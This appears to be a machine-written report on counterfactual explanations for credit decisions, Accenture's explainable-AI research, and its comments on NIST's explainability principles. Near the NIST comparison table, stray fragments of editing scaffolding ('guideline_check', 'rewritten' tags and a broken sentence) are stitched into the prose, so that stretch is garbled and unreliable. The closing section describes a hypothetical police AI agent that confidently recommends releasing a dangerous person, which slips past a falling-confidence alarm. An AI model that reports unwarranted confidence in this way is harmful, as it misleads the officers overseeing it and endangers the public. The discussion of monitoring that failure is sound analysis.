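The set $A_j(x)$ contains the changes that the person could make to feature $j$, together with their side effects. In a made-up case, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. He could reduce his loans to two, one or none. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but not with one, so two of these three options work and the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor scores 1 and his age scores 0. A counterfactual search looks for changes that alter the output, so it avoids useless ones, but it can still recommend impossible changes if the features have no limits.

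People also differ in which changes they find hard. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to imagine that a lender had refused them and choose between two sets of changes. They chose the set that was closer by a plain distance measure in about 64% of cases, and the one favoured by the researchers' fixed weights in only 36%. In a second study, 41 people first made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated personal weights. In new scenarios, these people preferred the option based on their own weights 80.2% of the time. They also had limits, and one person would not consider any change that needed a credit score above 780.

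This supports Mc Grath and colleagues' idea that how hard a change is depends on the person. It also suggests that neither of their weighting schemes measures that difficulty, since one uses the same weights for everyone and the other bases them on other applicants' characteristics. However, the choices were hypothetical.

An applicant can also win a model's approval without improving her finances. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, stress that counterfactual explanations reflect correlations in the training data. If people with fewer accounts happened to repay more often, closing an account might win approval without making the applicant any more likely to repay. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats a point from earlier research, that a counterfactual gives people a target without showing them how to reach it. If our invented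 applicant changes jobs to earn $40,000, and the model also counts time with an employer, the job change could lead the model to reject her.

An applicant who does exactly what an explanation recommends may still be refused credit. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* points out that she will probably assume that exceeding the target is safe, but with a complex model, saving more than the recommended amount can bring back the refusal. The paper proposes a card that states the limits of the advice. One sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells the applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks, but warns that this works only if she does not open a checking account.

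The lender may also replace the model. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, include the Accenture method among those that assume a fixed model. The advice to earn $40,000 in the invented example is fragile for this reason, because it leaves the applicant exactly on the boundary. Turbal and colleagues instead look for changes that a whole family of almost equally good models would accept. For a linear model, the altered applicant must satisfy:

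$$\hat\theta^{\top}x'-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}\;\ge\;t$$

The first term is her score under the current model, whose weights are $\hat\theta$, and $t$ is the approval threshold. The square root is the most her score could drop under any other model in the family. It grows with $\epsilon$, which limits how much worse the other models can fit the data than the current one does. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change.

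On the FICO data with neural networks, this method's advice held for every applicant in three tests with alternative models. Advice from T:Rex, an earlier method also meant to be robust, held for 83% of applicants when the researchers retrained the network from different random starting points, and for 1% or fewer in the two harsher tests. This method's advice required larger changes than T:Rex's, with an average distance of 3.53 compared with 3.12 in the retraining test and 5.06 compared with 2.77 in the harshest test. No such method can guarantee that the advice will still hold if a recession leads the lender to build a very different model.

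### Realistic changes and uncertainty

Accenture continued its own research with the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. After a pilot with a consumer goods company, it said in *Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) that it wanted to attach a confidence score to each explanation and include human input in the search. The resulting paper was *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021). Mc Grath and Costabello were again co-authors.

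Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, inputs with small and often meaningless alterations that flip the output. A search for the smallest change can easily return one. In the paper, Schut and colleagues therefore look for counterfactuals that are realistic (they resemble real cases of the target class) and unambiguous (they are not borderline).

They measure both with an ensemble of $M$ neural networks trained on the same task. The ensemble's average probability for a class $y$, and the uncertainty (entropy) of its prediction, are:

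$$\bar p(y\mid x')=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x')\qquad h(x')=-\sum_{y}\bar p(y\mid x')\log\bar p(y\mid x')$$

With two classes, entropy is highest when the networks' average probability is 0.5. If every network gives 0.5, the case is ambiguous and the uncertainty is *aleatoric*. If half give 0.95 and half give 0.05, they disagree, probably because their training data had few similar cases. That uncertainty is *epistemic* and suggests that the case is unrealistic. Pushing the average for the target class towards 1 reduces both kinds, so the search needs no separate term for realism. This relies on the networks disagreeing about strange inputs, which they don't always do.

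The algorithm changes one feature at a time to keep the total change small. At each step, it finds the feature with the most influence on the loss and changes it by a small fixed amount. It stops when the ensemble is confident enough in the target class or after a maximum number of steps. Unlike the 2018 method, it needs access to the model's internals to calculate each feature's influence, so it doesn't work on a black box.

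Schut and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, breast cancer diagnoses and Boston house prices, but not on credit. They measured realism with a score called IM1. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it, and do so badly when the input is unlike their training data. The score divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class, so lower is better. They compared their method with a leading method from 2019, which guides the search towards a typical case of the target class:

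| Dataset | IM1, new method | IM1, 2019 method | Size of change, new method | Size of change, 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.98 | 1.12 | 38.3 | 47.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 2.81 | 2.57 | 1.27 |
| Boston housing | 0.85 | 2.55 | 1.47 | 0.73 |

The new method was more realistic on all three datasets, but on the two that, like credit data, consist of tables, it needed changes about twice as large. The large gap on the cancer data is less certain than it looks, because Schut and colleagues could not reproduce the better score that the 2019 method's developers had reported. Others have since used the same idea. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a search that reduces epistemic uncertainty from the start, and aleatoric uncertainty only after the target class becomes the more likely one.

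The ensemble gives each explanation a measure of confidence, which was the first aim from 2020. Human input got much less attention. A person can lock features that an applicant can't change, but the search does not learn from anyone's preferences. Schut and colleagues also chose not to have people judge the explanations, because that is hard to do at scale and too slow for repeated tuning.

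## How the research reached clients and policy advice

By 2020, Accenture was recommending counterfactual explanations to executives and the US government, a year before Schut and colleagues published their improved method. The advice drew on the laboratory's credit research and on criteria for explanations that it had published in 2018.

### Six measures of an explanation

The criteria come from *Understanding Machines: Explainable AI*, a 2018 report by Accenture Labs. Two Accenture executives, Han and Lucini, in *Memorandum Regarding NIST's Draft Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, later restated them as six questions:

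| Measure | Question about the explanation |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | How hard does a person have to work to understand it? |
| Succinctness | How short is it? |
| Actionability | What can someone do with it? |
| Reusability | Could another AI system interpret it or use it? |
| Accuracy | How accurate is it? |
| Completeness | Does it account for the whole decision or only part? |

The counterfactual "you would have been accepted if you earned $5,000 more" is succinct, and it is actionable if the applicant can find better-paid work, but it is far from complete. Han and Lucini accept that one explanation may not satisfy every measure, and give the example of one that is complete, actionable and reusable but not succinct.

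Explanations meant for people are not usually expected to be reusable. The expectation here probably reflects the laboratory's work with knowledge graphs, since other software can read facts from a graph more easily than from a paragraph of text.

The accuracy question is too vague to be much use because it leaves open whether the explanation has to be accurate about the model or about the event. The list also has no scales. The Dublin researchers tested only part of the list, including the succinctness of counterfactuals but not their actionability.

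### Examples and advice for executives

Accenture used the laboratory's systems as examples for clients. Because it had built the expense and contract systems for its own auditors and quality assurance directors, it could use them to show clients how explainable AI worked inside a large company. There is no evidence that clients could buy either system.

The loan research is easier to trace. Luca Costabello and Rory McGrath, two of the researchers, described it on Accenture's technology blog in July 2019. It then appeared in Technology Vision, the company's annual forecast of technology trends. Accenture's *Technology Vision for Insurance 2020* (2020) describes a system that explains why an applicant was unsuccessful and offers the fewest changes that would lead to approval. This description overstates the published method, which minimised the total size of the changes, not their number,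 so its explanations could be long.

The insurance edition also suggests that insurers should be able to tell customers why their premium rose or why the company flagged their claim as possible fraud. Explaining a premium is much like explaining a loan decision, since the customer may be able to change something and pay less. Fraud is a harder case because a customer who learns that the insurer would have passed a claim $400 lower also learns how to get a false claim through.

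Accenture's *AI and Me* (2020), a presentation from the same series, recommends that executives look for sensitive areas where AI already makes decisions and prioritize adding explanations there, "such as counterfactual explanations". It also recommends that they plan for explanation from the start of new projects.

The first recommendation is practical, because a program that needs only a model's outputs can work with a system already running. But it is close to what Rudin warned against in 2018. The research behind it was also limited, since Mc Grath and colleagues had run no tests with people. The presentation uses a tool at TD Bank as its example of explanation in use, but doesn't connect the tool with the laboratory.

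### Two pilots

Accenture built a proof of concept for counterfactual explanations in 2019 and piloted it with a company that sells fast-moving consumer goods, such as packaged food and toiletries. In its 2020 summary, Accenture did not name the company, say which decisions the software explained or report any results. Consumer goods companies don't normally lend money to the public, so the pilot may have been quite different from the loan research.

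The pilot is therefore good evidence that a client was willing to try the method, but it provides no evidence that the client benefited. Accenture said it was building on the pilot to make counterfactuals "more robust and actionable", which suggests that the first version was not robust or actionable enough.

Another pilot had a named client but did not involve explanation research. According to Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the company developed a tool after a research hackathon with the Alan Turing Institute and piloted it with Allied Irish Banks. The tool helps data scientists find bias in data and models. Suppose a bank approves 60% of male loan applicants and 45% of female applicants. A fairness tool can reveal that gap but not why the bank refused a particular woman. Conversely, a model can give every refused applicant a true counterfactual and still discriminate.

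Accenture's responsible AI work also had a history separate from the Dublin group's research. HFS Research reports that Accenture launched a bias detection tool in June 2018, when the group's credit research was only just appearing. Accenture's responsible AI work reached a bank through the Allied Irish Banks pilot, but the pilot may not have included Accenture's explanation methods.

### The comments to NIST

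The clearest path from the research to public policy runs through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In August 2020 it published a draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and invited comments until 15 October, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Alexa, Explain Yourself!* (2020). Under the draft, an AI system should:

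- give evidence or reasons for all its outputs (explanation);
- make them understandable to individual users (meaningful);
- correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy);
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it is confident enough (knowledge limits).

The third principle is what researchers usually call fidelity.

Jinsook Han, Accenture's chief strategy officer, and Fernando Lucini, its chief data scientist, signed the company's reply. They repeated the Technology Vision advice almost word for word. They also asked NIST to include counterfactuals in its section on types of explanation, arguing that these are often more actionable than other kinds and work even for systems not designed to provide explanations. They gave the example of a rejected loan applicant and cited Costabello and McGrath's blog post. This path from a paper to a company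 blog to a government submission is the best-documented link between the laboratory and Accenture's advice.

In the reply, Han and Lucini recommend a paper on approximating black boxes with simpler formulas, praise a family of transparent models and mention the laboratory's experiments on people's preferences in counterfactuals. They do not mention knowledge graphs, the half of the Dublin research most closely associated with Lecue. He had left two years earlier, and that work was no longer part of the company's case for explainable AI.

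Han and Lucini also objected to a duty to explain everything. They argued that a streaming service might publish a general account of how its algorithm works, but should not have to justify each song it recommends, because a recommendation has no significant effect on anyone's finances or well-being. Explanations matter far more for mortgages and medical diagnoses. As a company that builds AI systems, Accenture would benefit from a narrower duty, but the argument seems right for songs. It is harder to apply to a website that chooses which job advertisements people see, because those choices could together affect someone's career even if each one looks trivial.

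Their weakest request was to rename "explanation accuracy" as "explanation quality". They reasoned that most current research is about quality, but what researchers study doesn't justify expecting less of AI systems. Under the new name, a clear, short and useful explanation could score well even if it misdescribed the model. They seem to have seen the value of separating accuracy from quality elsewhere, since they asked NIST to use the word "fidelity" when discussing models that explain themselves.

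They were also only partly right to equate knowledge limits with measuring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few similar cases. The final NIST text gives the example of a bird-recognition system that receives a photograph too blurry for it to identify the bird. More training photographs might not help, because the information is missing from the picture.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published the final version in September 2021. It met some of Accenture's requests:

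| Accenture's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Say when a system needs no explanation | Accepts that some AI systems may not need explanations, but doesn't say which |
| Rename "explanation accuracy" | Keeps the name |
| Use the term "fidelity" | Calls explanation accuracy "closely related" to fidelity |
| Treat trust as a job for business leaders, not mainly developers | Drops the draft's passage on developers, without adding one on leaders |
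| Define "high-stakes" | Refers in the introduction to decisions that affect a person's life, with no definition |
| Acknowledge the dispute over whether understandable models are less accurate | Sets out both sides, including Rudin's |
| Add counterfactuals to the types of explanation | Replaces that section, and covers counterfactuals under methods and evaluation |

source's absence of one, so none is needed.
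</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The first and most important change narrowed the scope. The draft principle, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), called for reasons "for all outputs". The final principles apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable.

It is hard to tell how much Accenture influenced these changes, because Phillips and colleagues credit a public workshop and the comments as a whole, and other organisations made similar points. For example, the engineers' association IEEE also asked NIST to replace the section on types of explanation and to define accuracy. One small edit, however, looks like a response to Accenture. The draft said that "good" counterfactuals identify the smallest change that would alter a decision. Han and Lucini replied that this is the definition of a counterfactual explanation,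 and the final version omits the word "good".

NIST went in the opposite direction on the renaming. Phillips and colleagues write that the principle "imposes veracity" on explanations, and they distinguish this from whether the system's decision was correct. For example, a lender's model can wrongly refuse a good borrower and still produce an accurate explanation of why it refused her.

### Corcoran and the responsible AI practice

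Accenture's advice on governing AI increasingly came from its responsible AI practice. In comments on NIST's later framework for managing AI risks, Accenture describes Accenture Labs as a place to develop new concepts and the responsible AI practice as a separate group concerned with the ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI.

Medb Corcoran led Accenture Labs in Ireland and was also the company's global responsible AI lead for technology innovation. She worked on the Allied Irish Banks project and co-wrote a 2021 report with Patrick Connolly of Accenture Research and Ray Eitel-Porter, the global lead for responsible AI.

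For that report, Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly (2021), in *Responsible AI*, interviewed practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents. They found that some organisations had principles for AI but struggled to turn them into everyday practice, and they recommended work in four areas, which they call pillars:

- The organisational pillar covers new ways of working and cooperation between people and machines.
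- The operational pillar covers governance.
- The technical pillar covers systems that are trustworthy and "explainable by design".
- The reputational pillar ties a company's mission for responsible AI to its values.

Explanation is thus one part of one pillar. Eitel-Porter and colleagues name no method for it in their summary, and Accenture assessed clients with 25 questions about their motives, their difficulties and the maturity of their people, processes and technology. Eitel-Porter and colleagues write that companies with the right structures from the start earned nearly three times the return on their AI investments. Such companies are probably better managed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that responsible AI caused the difference.

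Corcoran's double role made it easy for research to reach the practice, but the client work that names her is mostly about fairness and governance. The largest example is Veritas, a consortium set up by Singapore's central bank to help financial companies apply the bank's principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Accenture's *Creating groundbreaking guidelines for responsible AI* (2022) lists Corcoran as a member of the team and includes a method for assessing transparency among the results. The method helps a company decide how much explanation a model's predictions need, which is close to the Dublin group's subject. However, The Asian Banker credits the method to Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera, and credits Accenture with work on fairness, ethics and the first version of the consortium's software.

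Accenture helped spread the method. According to finews.asia's *MAS Releases AI Toolkit*, Accenture and Bank of China were main developers of the second version of the Veritas Toolkit. That version added the transparency assessment, as *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, notes.

Accenture also drew on expertise in explanation from outside the laboratory. Vector Institute's *Scaling AI* describes how the company used that Canadian research institute to help clients with difficult questions about interpreting models. Any advice a client received on explaining its AI therefore may not have come from the Dublin laboratory.

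### What the services offer now

Explainability is now one part of a much wider service at Accenture. The company's *AI ethics & governance* page divides the work into principles and governance, risk and policy, technology, and culture and training. It lists tools for explainability, fairness, robustness, traceability and privacy under technology, but doesn't describe them. In an April 2025 interview with the magazine LEADERS, Arnab Chakraborty, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said Accenture's governance frameworks build fairness, explainability and risk mitigation into AI systems "from day one". He also described an internal compliance programme covering more than 779,000 employees.

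Accenture appears not to have published results from any client's use of its explanation methods. The three case studies on its service page are about inclusion at a retailer, the Veritas project and fairness in retail banking. Useful results would include the share of refused applicants who followed a counterfactual's advice and later got a loan, or the number of wrong decisions that staff caught because of an explanation. Without such figures, a client has to rely on the research papers, which don't measure these outcomes.

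There is also no public evidence that Lecue's knowledge-graph methods became part of a service. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence R&D* page lists explainable AI as a focus of the laboratory but describes no work on it. The page mentions a model from the Dublin office with a built-in knowledge graph, but that model recommends training plans to employees. Accenture's newer expense-checking system came from the team that runs AI for the company's internal IT, and Accenture presents it as a way to catch more violations with fewer false alarms, not as a way to explain violations. The methods could still be in use in confidential projects, which are common at a consulting company.

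The newest paper, *How public-safety leaders can build trust in AI agents* (Slessor, Tang and Connolly, 2026), discusses a different kind of system, software that carries out tasks for police forces with some independence. Connolly also co-wrote the 2021 report, but the 2026 paper gives its authors' personal views, not Accenture's official position. In the paper, explaining a decision largely means keeping records. A decision trace lists the agent's inputs, the tools it used, its intermediate decisions and its final output. Other records show when the agent passed a case to a person and which instructions were in force at the time. An "explainability summary" then puts these records into plain language for a court or a public inquiry.

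Such records would help a defence lawyer find out what an agent did. They would be less useful for explaining why its underlying model selected one step over another, and a plain-language summary can misstate the reasons, as an imitation tree can. Slessor and colleagues offer no test of whether the summaries are faithful.

One of their examples shows how much this could matter. An agent mistakenly recommends releasing a dangerous person from custody because the case is unlike any it has seen, but it reports high confidence, so the officer doesn't question it. They would require a person to step in when a situation is new, but they don't explain how the agent would recognise a new situation. They also propose an alarm for falling confidence, which wouldn't go off here because the agent's confidence is high. Ensembles like the one Schut and colleagues used might help, but the 2026 paper doesn't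 mention them.
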